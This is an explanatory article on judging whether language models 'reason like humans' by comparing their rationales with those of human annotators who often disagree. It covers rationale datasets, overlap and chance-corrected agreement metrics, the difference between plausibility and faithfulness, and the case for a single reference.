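# Judging Whether a Model Reasons Like Humans When the Human Annotators Disagree

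## How a model's reasoning is compared with human judgments

Language models often give a reason along with an answer, such as the words that make a message abusive, the passage that supports a claim, or the steps that lead to a number. Researchers commonly judge those reasons by comparing them with the reasons that human annotators (called assessors in search evaluation) gave for the same item. They score the model against a reference, which is one human judgment or a set of them. They then treat a high score as a sign that the model reasons like a human or, in a common phrase, is "right for the right reasons". But annotators who give the same answer often give different reasons for it, and someone has to decide which of those reasons the model should match.

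### What people mark

A rationale is the words, passage or short explanation that someone gives as the reason for a label. In text classification it is usually a set of highlighted words. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers label each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. When the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that could justify that label, on average between five and six of the post's roughly 23 words. The highlighters had not always labelled the post themselves, so some may have been justifying a decision they had not made.

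Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, consider that practice error-prone and have annotators mark evidence only for a label they chose themselves. For the sentiment of a review, annotators mark every word that shows evidence for the label. For common-sense questions, they mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence. These instructions can lead annotators to mark different words. Someone looking for evidence in "dull, dull, dull" might mark all three words, even though removing any one of them wouldn't change anyone's mind.

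In search evaluation, people make relevance judgments by deciding whether, or how well, a document or passage answers a query. Assessors can't read a whole collection for every query, so organisers pool the top-ranked documents from each competing system, and assessors read only those. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The collection had about a million news stories in each of four languages. Assessors from the US standards institute NIST sorted pooled documents into four grades, from "very valuable" to "irrelevant", and highlighted useful passages when they first came across them.

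The text that assessors highlight as relevant serves as a rationale for their relevance judgments. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) used an older Wikipedia collection in which assessors had highlighted all and only the relevant text in each document, and asked language models to do the same. The models' passages differed considerably from the human ones, especially when a long document contained only a short relevant passage.

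The newest material for comparison is the steps in a chain of reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest wrong step, if any, in a set of model-written solutions that was eventually reduced to 3,400. They asked only for the earliest because a later step may follow logically from a wrong number, and whether such a step is "correct" is debatable.

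*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) deals with that ambiguity by having annotators judge separately whether a step is relevant, whether a source supports its facts, and whether it follows from the steps before it. In one example, a chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, yet the concluding step counts as logically correct. Two careful annotators asked only whether that step is sound could disagree without either making a mistake.

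### From several people to one stored answer

Researchers usually collect several judgments per item and store the majority label. Mathew and colleagues did this and set aside 919 posts on which all three annotators had chosen different classes. Zheng and colleagues began with three experts per solution and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded solutions that never reached that agreement, and the whole process removed about 30%. For each remaining solution, they stored a single integer, the position of the first error, or −1 if there was none. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a newer benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, likewise has three people look for the first wrong step and keeps only annotations backed by a majority. Jacovi and colleagues collected five judgments per step, moved the 18% of chains containing a step on which fewer than three annotators agreed into a separate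 file, and tested systems on the rest. A score on any of these sets therefore measures how well a model agrees with people on items where people mostly agree with each other.

When annotators highlight words, researchers take the vote separately for each word. For each film review in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) excluded annotators who had labelled the review incorrectly, averaged the others' marks for each word, and applied a cutoff of one half. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) instead keeps every word that anyone marked, and some researchers record the share of annotators who marked each word.

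Search collections often rely on a single judge instead of a vote. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) describes a collection in which the person who wrote a query also judged its documents, with one assessor for each language. In contrast, *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese collection, has four domain experts judge the same 20 documents per query. With a single judge, no disagreement is recorded, and readers can easily mistake that for agreement.

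The conversion of grades into points also affects how much a disagreement counts. Lawrie and colleagues store their four grades, "very valuable", "valuable", "topical" and "irrelevant", as 3, 1, 0 and 0. If two assessors split between "topical" and "irrelevant", the credit is the same either way, but a split between "valuable" and "very valuable" changes it threefold. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) also uses a four-level scale, but its yes-or-no measures use a single cutoff between "related" and "highly relevant". Some stored judgments don't come from humans. For the RAGTIME reports, a language model supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 judgments on whether a cited document supports a sentence, because of an error in sending the work to assessors.

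### Measuring the match

The conventions for scoring highlighted words come largely from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2020), a benchmark that put seven existing datasets with human rationales into one format. The datasets cover film reviews, fact-checking, reading comprehension, clinical trials and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither). The benchmark's models are long obsolete, but *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes its measures as the common practice in explainable hate speech detection.

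In an invented example, three annotators all label an eight-word post offensive. Annotator A marks words 1, 2 and 3 as the reason, B marks words 2, 3 and 4, and C marks words 6 and 7.

Token-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's selected words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference words that the model selected). It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the sum of the two set sizes. A and B share two words and marked three each, so their token-F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Intersection-over-union, or IOU, divides the number of shared words by the number of words marked in either set, which for A and B gives 2/4, or 0.50. DeYoung and colleagues count a match when IOU is above 0.5, then compute an F1 score from the matches. Jakobsen and colleagues also count an IOU of exactly 0.5, so A and B match under their convention but not under DeYoung's.

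Recall is also a weak measure when annotators mark only some of the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence for the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all the evidence. If an annotator stopped after the first good reason, a model that finds the second one instead loses points.

Overlap also comes cheap. A program that marks all eight words has selected nothing, yet its token-F1 with A is 0.55. Brandl and Eberle prefer Cohen's kappa for this reason: F1 ignores luck, and it drifts upward as the share of marked words approaches one half. Kappa starts from the observed agreement, p_o, and subtracts the agreement that the two marking rates would produce by chance, p_e:

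κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A and B agree on six of the eight words (both mark two and both leave four unmarked), so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.75. Each marks three of the eight words, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is (3/8)² + (5/8)², or 0.53, and kappa is 0.47. Kappa is exactly 0 for the program that marks every word, and −0.43 for A and C, which is worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles missing annotations, and on graded scales it can count small disagreements less than large ones. A, B and C all chose the same label, but their alpha over the eight words is −0.08, so they agree on the reasons no more than if they had marked words at random.

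Correcting for chance can change how a published result looks. Jakobsen and colleagues report an average token-F1 of 0.29 with human rationales across 16 models, using one common method of extracting the words a model relied on. Their annotators marked about 30 to 33% of the words, and the models' selections were cut to similar lengths, so random marking would score about 0.3. A chance-corrected score should also be compared with how well the annotators agree with each other. On a set of climate claims, the best model that Brandl and Eberle tested reached a kappa of 0.24 with the averaged human marks, while the three annotators averaged 0.36 with each other.

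Other metrics are used for judgments about reasoning steps and documents. On ProcessBench, a model either identifies the step that the dataset records as the error or misses it, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. Search metrics rate a system higher when it ranks high-scoring documents near the top.

### Plausible, faithful, correct

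All of these overlap scores measure plausibility, which is how well a model's stated or extracted reasons match the reasons people give, or more loosely, how convincing people find them. Faithfulness is how well those reasons reflect what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. Correctness concerns only the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an interpretation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful.

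Correctness, plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other two. Suppose a moderation model labels the eight-word post offensive because its author has been reported before, but displays words 5 and 8, which no annotator marked, as its reason. The label is correct, but the displayed reason is neither plausible nor faithful. If the model labels a harmless joke between friends offensive because the author has been reported before, but displays the one rude word in it, the displayed reason is plausible but not faithful, and the label is wrong. If it labels the joke offensive because of three exclamation marks and displays those, the reason is faithful but not plausible, and the label is still wrong.

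Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input. DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the drop in the model's confidence when the displayed words are removed, and sufficiency as the drop when only those words remain. If a model gives the post a 0.90 probability of being offensive, 0.30 without words 2 and 3, and 0.85 with only words 2 and 3, then comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score suggest that the words mattered to the prediction.

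A model can predict accurately, and arguably give faithful explanations, without selecting the words that people highlight. ERASER includes a model built by Lei and colleagues in 2016, in which one component picks words and another decides from those words alone. Trained without human rationales, it scored 0.920 on the sentiment of film reviews and 0.012 on the IOU-based match with human highlights. DeYoung and colleagues count such models as faithful by construction because the deciding component sees only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg would say this claim still needs to be verified, and it doesn't explain why the first component picked those words.

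Explanations of a single model can also rank in opposite orders on the two properties. For another classifier on the same film reviews, attention weights scored 0.417 on a ranking measure of agreement with the human marks, while LIME, a method that probes a model with altered inputs, scored 0.280. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.187 to 0.129.

A model can also reach the correct answer through faulty steps. Zheng and colleagues studied solutions by open models from 2024 and found at least one faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level set.

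Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a reason is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Interference tests avoid that problem but rely on assumptions of their own, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. A comparison with annotators can therefore show, at most, that the reasons a model displays resemble the reasons people give. It cannot show whether the model reached its answer as a person would.

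### Three models and one post

Three hypothetical models all label the eight-word post offensive. They are equally correct, and the removal tests give no reason to doubt the faithfulness of any of them, so only their match with people is left to compare. Model X displays words 2 and 3, Model Y displays words 6 and 7, and Model Z displays all four. Their token-F1 with each annotator is as follows.

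| | A (words 1, 2, 3) | B (words 2, 3, 4) | C (words 6, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (2, 3) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Model Y (6, 7) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model Z (2, 3, 6, 7) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

When annotators give different reasons, it can be unclear which model reasons most like a human. Suppose three models are compared with three annotators. Model X's reasons are close to those of two annotators but have nothing in common with the third's. Model Y gives exactly the same reasons as one annotator and none of the others' reasons. Model Z shares some reasons with each annotator, but no annotator gave the same combination.

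## How often people give different reasons for the same answer

Annotators A, B and C chose the same label, but they agreed on which words to mark slightly less than they would have by marking at random. Real annotators usually agree more than that, but they still often give different reasons for the same answer. Estimates of how often this happens range from about one item in eight to more than half, depending on what researchers collect and how they count.

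### Marked words

HateXplain has three annotators per post, and they agree moderately on both labels and reasons. Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. For HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, they report 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words. HateBRXplain's two expert annotators decided only whether a comment was offensive, a simpler choice than HateXplain's three-way split.

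The HateXplain agreement figures don't establish that workers agreed more on reasons than on labels. The workers highlighted words only after the majority had settled the label, so they knew which label they had to justify. The two alphas also measure agreement on different units, whole posts for labels and single words for reasons. The label figure is itself unsettled, because Mathew and colleagues themselves put it at 0.46, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) lists 0.46 as the agreement on rationales.

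By a rough calculation, an alpha of 0.49 means that an average pair of people share three or four highlighted words in a post, and each marks about two that the other doesn't. Two people who highlighted at random, at the usual rate of about 5.5 words in 23, would differ on about 36% of the words. An alpha of 0.49 roughly halves that to 18%, or a little over four words. Agreement is probably higher than average on posts with one unmistakable slur and lower on posts like the one that A, B and C read.

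Agreement on words also depends on the task. For *Learning to Explain*, two people checked rationales that a language model had drafted. Their alpha was 0.84 on 195 sentences labelled for sentiment and 0.64 on 51 labelled for grammaticality. A single word such as "excellent" largely determines a sentence's sentiment, while a grammatical error often involves how several words fit together. The average rationale had three words for sentiment and fifteen for grammaticality. Both alphas are probably too high, because the two people started from the same draft.

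In *MFTCXplain* (2025), two annotators assigned moral categories such as care, fairness and betrayal to each Portuguese tweet and highlighted the words that supported each category. Their kappa was above 0.6 for every category and above 0.8 for four of them. The average word-level similarity of their highlights was 0.63. Unlike kappa, that figure isn't corrected for chance, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the annotators agreed less on the words than on the categories.

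### What highlighted words leave out

Two people can highlight the same words for different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx* (2025), a study of explanations in natural language inference, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One argued that people don't typically wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Annotators also sometimes highlight different words but write essentially the same explanation.

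Overlap scores can therefore overstate or understate how much annotators' reasons agree. In the eight-word post, A and B both marked words 2 and 3, but A may have done so because the words form a slur, and B because they are part of a threat. A and C marked no word in common, yet they may have objected to the same insult, which the post makes twice. The highlights alone don't show whether either is true.

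The problem is worst when the reason isn't in the text. In *LiTEx*, explanations that relied on world knowledge came with short highlights, because annotators could mark the words that brought the knowledge to mind but not the knowledge itself. A model that selects "tank top" scores well against either annotator, regardless of how it connects the tank top to Alaska.

### Written explanations

Free-text explanations show more of the annotator's inference. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 native English speakers label pairs of sentences for natural language inference and explain their choices. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations for 122 items, at least ten per item. The researchers chose mostly hard items, including 110 on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed on a label.

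In one item, a speaker says they are sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called this a contradiction for different reasons. One said the speaker is talking about winter, not summer. The other said someone who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer. The first annotator assumed both sentences were about the same season, while the second didn't need that assumption and instead guessed at the speaker's tastes.

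Jiang and colleagues found 16 items (about 13%) for which people chose the same label for very different reasons. They counted reasons as different if the explanations focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to account for these cases. The explanations showed that annotators had misread a sentence in six responses, across three items, and all six had labels that differed from the other annotators' labels. Variation arose more often, in 28 items, because annotators took the sentences to be about different questions. One item includes the claim that a commentator has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators considered whether the following was large, and others considered whether air strikes were the reason for it.

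*LiTEx* gives a much higher figure than 13%. It sorts explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. Six rely on the text, such as the meaning of a word, a logical conflict, or the fact that the first sentence doesn't mention something. The other two rely on knowledge of the world, either plain facts or expectations about how people and things usually behave. The explanations came from e-SNLI, a dataset in which three people had each explained a label that was already fixed. One trained annotator sorted the explanations for 1,002 items. On a separate set of 201 explanations, the annotator and a second one reached a kappa of 0.86, so people can apply the categories consistently.

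On 613 of the 1,002 items, or 61%, the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78% when the second sentence followed from the first, 57% when it contradicted the first, and 48% when it did neither (a "neutral" item). The lower figure for neutral items makes sense because people who call an item neutral mostly point out that the first sentence doesn't mention something.

The method may account for some of the 61%. The researchers split long explanations with several inferences, so one person could supply two categories. But the splitting produced only 102 extra pieces. Even if each had turned a different item from uniform to mixed, 511 items (51%) would still be mixed. Sorting errors also raise the figure, because misclassifying one explanation out of three is enough to make a uniform item look mixed.

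Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same eight categories to LiveNLI and to VariErr, another dataset whose annotators explained their own labels. They studied four annotators in each dataset. When all four chose the same label, two of their explanations fell into the same category 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% of the time in LiveNLI.

Jiang and colleagues got 13% for LiveNLI by counting the items on which people with the same label gave very different explanations. Hong and colleagues got 38% by counting the pairs of explanations that fell into different categories, using only the 25 items where their four annotators agreed on the label. The e-SNLI explanations can also be counted by pairs, which puts them on roughly the same scale. Each item has three explanations, which make three pairs. All three pairs match if the explanations fall into one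 category, one pair matches if they fall into two, and none match if they fall into three. Overall, about 55% of the pairs match.

The categories are also broad enough to hide differences. In the first sentence of one LiveNLI item, an author starts with hunches about what can go wrong in the management of agencies, and the second sentence states that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators called this a contradiction, but for different reasons. One argued that someone who plans to write about a subject probably knows enough about it, and the other argued that the author had offered evidence. Hong and colleagues filed both explanations under expectations about the world.

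The same item shows that people can give the same reason for different labels. Two other annotators observed that the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. One concluded that the second sentence could be true or false and chose neutral, while the other chose contradiction.

People seem to give different kinds of reason for the same label more often than they choose different labels for the same kind of reason. In both datasets, pairs of annotators who gave the same kind of reason agreed more on the label than pairs who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. Hong and colleagues conclude that reasons vary more than labels do. Part of the difference comes from how the categories are defined, though. Someone who points out that the text doesn't mention something will nearly always choose neutral, whereas someone who chooses contradiction could have several kinds of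 reason.

Annotators also favoured different kinds of reason. One of the four annotators in LiveNLI relied on expectations about the world in 54% of their explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%.

### Explaining someone else's label

The LiveNLI annotators explained their own labels, while the e-SNLI annotators and some of the people who highlighted words for HateXplain explained labels that other people had settled on. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation "ecologically valid" when the same person provides both the label and the explanation, and points out that many datasets don't meet this condition.

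The difference matters most for people who would have chosen another label. Someone who thinks a comment is a harmless joke may have to highlight the words that make it offensive. They will probably find some, but they will be guessing what bothered other people. The same 2023 study cites earlier evidence that people are also biased against explanations for labels they disagree with.

Asking annotators to explain a fixed label also removes some reasons from the data. Suppose two people think one sentence contradicts another, and a third thinks it neither contradicts nor follows from it. If all three have to explain why the sentences contradict each other, the dataset will omit the third person's reasons for doubting that they do. If a model gives those reasons, there will be no human explanation to compare them with.

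When people explain a label someone else chose, their explanations show which arguments people can find for that answer. Explanations people write as they choose a label themselves are better evidence of how they reached it, but not proof, because people can rationalise their own choices.

People may give more varied reasons when they defend a label they were given than when they explain their own. The matching rate is lowest in e-SNLI, where the labels were given, at about 55%, compared with 62% and 76% in the two datasets where people explained their own labels. But the datasets also differ in their sentences and annotators, so this comparison can't show whether being given a label makes people's reasons more varied.

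### When one person's reason changes

A person can also keep the same label but change their reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 items whose first sentence was originally a caption for a photograph. Five annotators, from a pool of 21, judged each item twice. They first decided whether the second sentence followed from the caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph. Each time they gave a label, an explanation and a confidence rating.

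The researchers then compared each person's two explanations for the 170 items where the disagreement between annotators had changed, either in size or in how it was spread over the labels. Of the 850 pairs of explanations, 414 had a different label and a different reason, 234 had the same label and reason, and 157 had the same label but a different reason. Most of the others were too brief or generic to classify, or had a new label with the same reason. So when people kept their label and explained it clearly, they gave a different reason 40% of the time. One researcher classified all the pairs, and a second independently classified 101 of them, with a kappa of 0.74 between the two.

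The 40% doesn't measure disagreement between people, and it may not hold for other items. Riedler and colleagues left out the 55 items whose labels hadn't changed at all or had switched unanimously. They also gave people new evidence, and people can sensibly cite a detail in a photograph that the caption didn't mention. But the result shows that a person who gives the same answer twice may not have the same reason both times, so it's even less safe to infer a shared reason when two people give the same answer.

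### Reasoning steps

People who annotate a chain of reasoning usually judge a model's reasons instead of supplying their own, but they can still disagree about whether a step is good. For REVEAL, their dataset of step-by-step answers, Jacovi and colleagues collected five judgments per step from a pool of 13 annotators. Alpha was 0.49 for whether a source supported a step and 0.46 for whether a step followed logically from earlier ones. The researchers set aside 18% of the answers as indecisive because of such disagreements.

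Two studies report much higher agreement. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked what role each step plays in a model's reasoning, such as stating a plan, recalling a fact or drawing an inference. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked whether the evidence and earlier steps support each step.

| | Annotators | Question about each step | Alpha |
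|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues | 13, with five per item | Does a source support it? (four options) | 0.49 |
| | | Does it follow from earlier steps? | 0.46 |
| Lee and colleagues | four of the researchers, with two per chain | What role does it play? (eight options) | 0.89 |
| | | How does it connect to other steps? | 0.92 |
| Chu and colleagues | six, with two per answer | Do the evidence and earlier steps support it? | 0.73 |

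Chu and colleagues also asked whether the reasoning as a whole addressed the question and whether it supported the answer. In one of their examples, a model is asked which film's director was born first, "Moonstruck" or "Please Give". It correctly works out that the director of "Moonstruck" was, but then answers "Please Give". Every step is sound and the reasoning addresses the question, but it doesn't support the answer. Alpha was 0.74 for the first judgment and 0.80 for the second.

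Both 2026 teams calculated alpha from independent judgments, before anyone discussed or resolved the differences, so adjudication doesn't explain the higher figures. But adjudication does mean that later users can't see the original disagreements in the final labels. In Chu and colleagues' study, 32% of the answers had at least one disagreement or inconsistency that another person had to resolve.

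The annotators for Lee and colleagues, Chu and colleagues, and REVEAL all worked on ready-made steps, so this does little to explain why the results differ. One of the researchers had divided the text for Lee and colleagues, and REVEAL's steps were generally one sentence each. Fixed steps may still explain part of the difference between judging steps and highlighting words, since people who highlight words also have to decide where the evidence begins and ends.

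Training probably matters more. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026), annotators sorted sentences by what they contributed to the explanation of a code change. Their kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.79 over successive rounds. Lee and colleagues' annotators had an even greater advantage because they had helped develop the categories. But Jacovi and colleagues also ran three pilot rounds to select and train annotators, so a lack of training can't fully explain REVEAL's lower figures.

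A rise in kappa also doesn't show that the earlier disagreements were mistakes, because annotators may have learned to settle doubtful cases in the same way. In the study of code changes, the remaining disagreements arose mainly when a reason was spread over several sentences, when one sentence fitted two categories, or when annotators differed in technical knowledge or interpretation. Training can give annotators a common rule for sentences that fit two categories, but those sentences remain ambiguous.

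Much of the difference in agreement between REVEAL and ReasoningFlow comes from what the annotators were asked. A correct calculation and an incorrect one play the same role in a chain of reasoning, so Lee and colleagues' annotators could agree on the role without agreeing on whether the calculation was right. The researchers later used a language model to judge whether the steps were valid. Their high alpha therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of disagreement about which steps are sound.

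Chu and colleagues' question is much closer to the ones in REVEAL, so their result is the more informative comparison. But they asked for a yes-or-no decision, while REVEAL's annotators had to choose between full support, partial support, contradiction and no support. Jacovi and colleagues examined the steps their annotators disagreed on. They thought the way the options were defined had contributed to 24% of the disagreements over factual support. In 26%, the difficulty was deciding how much general knowledge or inference an annotator could add to the source.

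Chu and colleagues had also removed many difficult cases before the annotators saw them. They excluded 434 of 1,300 questions, mostly because the evidence lacked a necessary link or the question was ambiguous. Of the excluded questions, 345 were among the 600 from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. REVEAL also uses questions from MuSiQue, but its questions were not screened in this way. Some of REVEAL's other questions ask for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Of the logical steps its annotators disagreed on, 42% involved a problem with a calculation or unit and 31% involved an unclear reference or standard.

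The screening and the simpler question together probably explain a good part of the gap between 0.73 and REVEAL's figures of just under 0.5. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The higher figure shows how much trained people can agree on clear questions with sufficient evidence. There is little reason to expect the same agreement on the questions that Chu and colleagues removed.

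The alphas can also make the disagreement sound larger than it is. If 90% of steps are sound, two people who randomly label 90% of them as sound will disagree on only 18%. If real annotators disagree on 5%, their alpha is only 0.72. In the part of REVEAL that Jacovi and colleagues kept, 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. If that rate held throughout the dataset, an alpha of 0.46 would mean that two annotators differed on about 12% of the steps. But a chain has several steps, and a dispute over one is enough to put the whole chain in doubt.

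These figures cover only the verdict on a step, and two people can reject the same step for different reasons. Jacovi and colleagues collected a written justification with every label partly because of this. Chu and colleagues' screening gives an idea of how often reasons differ. Two screeners independently rejected the same 322 questions, and each chose the main reason from a list of five. They chose different reasons for 67 of the questions, about one in five, even though they had a fixed order of priority for questions with more than one fault.

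## The view that there is one right reference and disagreement is error

People who believe in a single right reference treat disagreement between annotators as measurement error, like the slightly different lengths three people might get when measuring the same table. They think there are facts about which words make a post offensive and whether a reasoning step is sound, and that annotators report these facts with varying success. On this view, annotators' judgments matter only as evidence of the facts, and a model should match the facts.

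Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write this view as an equation. (They also develop a rival version, in which the truth can differ between annotators.) When annotator i labels item j on occasion t, the label is

Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, the same for every annotator, and ε_ijt is the error. Chew and colleagues trace the error to the item, the annotator and the occasion, and give examples from fact-checking. Two people might both call a false claim about coffee and depression "unverifiable" because the claim itself is hard to judge. Someone without medical knowledge might reject a true claim about vitamin D every time they see it. A distracted annotator might mislabel a claim about Venus that they had labelled correctly before. This last case is the clearest kind of error because the annotator's two answers contradict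 each other.

Adding annotators reduces the effect of one person's distraction or ignorance, since other people are unlikely to make mistakes on the same items. It doesn't help with an item that misleads everyone.

### Why agreement matters, and how to get more of it

A measurement should be repeatable. If two equally careful teams would mark different words in the same posts, a model's score depends partly on which team a researcher hired. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) therefore treats agreement as a precondition for valid data. It argues that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories don't suit the material. It adds that agreement isn't enough, because two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

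Better instructions can raise agreement a great deal. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one using a short definition and the other using detailed guidelines.

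| What annotators had to go on | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Their own feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't increase agreement, so the detail in the guidelines seems to have done so. A kappa of 0.78 shows that twenty people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is right. Röttger and colleagues recommend detailed guidelines for people who want a model to apply one chosen standard, such as a social media company with a content policy. The correct label is then the one that fits the policy, and a disagreement means that someone misapplied the policy or that the policy has a gap. Written rules also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. But a model that matches these labels gives the answers the policy calls for, and the annotators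 might not agree with the policy. The experiment covered only labels, so it doesn't show whether guidelines would improve agreement as much on which words justify a label.

In natural language inference, some disagreements come from questions the instructions didn't cover. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists three: whether the two sentences refer to the same thing, whether they refer to the same time, and how to treat a second sentence that is itself a question. For example, a line in the guidelines could have settled whether to assume that the sentences about being sick of winter and sick of summer refer to the same season.

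Careful review also removes some disagreement. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments and their context, reviewed their differences. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreeing if both could be true, they agreed on at least 72% for every question. Only the corrections support the view that disagreement is error, because neither annotator is mistaken when both answers are true. Most of the remaining disagreements came from interpretations that the annotators recognised as valid.

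Disagreement can also remain after the guidelines are revised. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find and fill gaps in its instructions, then had five people label each item independently. It attributes the remaining disagreements to borderline cases, partly because all five annotators chose different labels only about 1% of the time. That is weak evidence that the guidelines were clear, because an unclear rule often has two plausible readings and would split annotators between two labels, not five. Someone who believes in a single right reference could reasonably ask for another revision.

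Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, would expect another round to help with some questions and not others. The number of times the name "Susan" appears in a document has one answer, and anyone who gets a different number has miscounted. But whether a remark is sexist depends partly on the experiences and beliefs of the person judging it. Kraus and Kroll argue that guidelines can't define such concepts exhaustively without losing touch with how people use them. They recount a study of television violence whose researchers worked hard for high agreement, but whose categories grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coding was repeatable, but few viewers would have recognised it as a measure of violence.

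### When something other than people can check a step

The case for a single reference is strongest when the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose one step in a solution is that a price cut of 20% followed by one of 30% makes a total cut of 50%, and two of three annotators accept it. Those two are wrong, however many other annotators agree with them, because the new price is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the old one, which is a total cut of 44%.

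A proof checker is a program that makes such checks systematic. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by rules its designers fixed in advance. Where a checker is available, its result is the standard, and annotators are at best a slower and less reliable way to get the same result. But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement of a problem matches the question people wanted answered, and whether a valid step is relevant.

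People also seem to disagree less when there is a definite answer to compare with. In their study of reasoning over several facts, Chu and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about whether the final answer was correct in only 0.3% of responses, but disagreed about whether a step was sound, for at least one step, in 22.9%. Part of the gap arises because each response has several steps but only one final answer, so the steps give annotators more chances to disagree.

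All of this supports a standard for correctness, not for human-aligned reasoning. If one model gives 44% as the total of the two price cuts and another gives 50%, the first is correct, but the second matches most of the annotators and may have made the same mistake for the same reason. A model could also prove a theorem by a route that no mathematician would think of, and a proof checker would accept every step. A researcher who uses the checker as the reference can say that the model reasons correctly, but needs other evidence to say that it reasons like a human.

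One reply is that a human-aligned model should match what people would accept on reflection. The two annotators who accepted the 50% would presumably change their minds if they saw the multiplication, so their original verdicts were annotation errors and can be left out of the reference without loss. This works well for arithmetic, but no similar calculation would show annotator C that words 6 and 7 aren't what makes the eight-word post offensive.

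### How researchers arrive at one reference

Without an independent check, researchers have to work back from the judgments to the truth. The simplest way is majority vote, which rests on a piece of probability. If three annotators each get a yes-or-no item right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

But if the item is deceptive and each annotator has only a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority's chance falls to 35%. Voting improves accuracy only when annotators are more likely to be right than wrong. Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn in *Beyond Consensus* that on complex tasks the true experts may be outnumbered.

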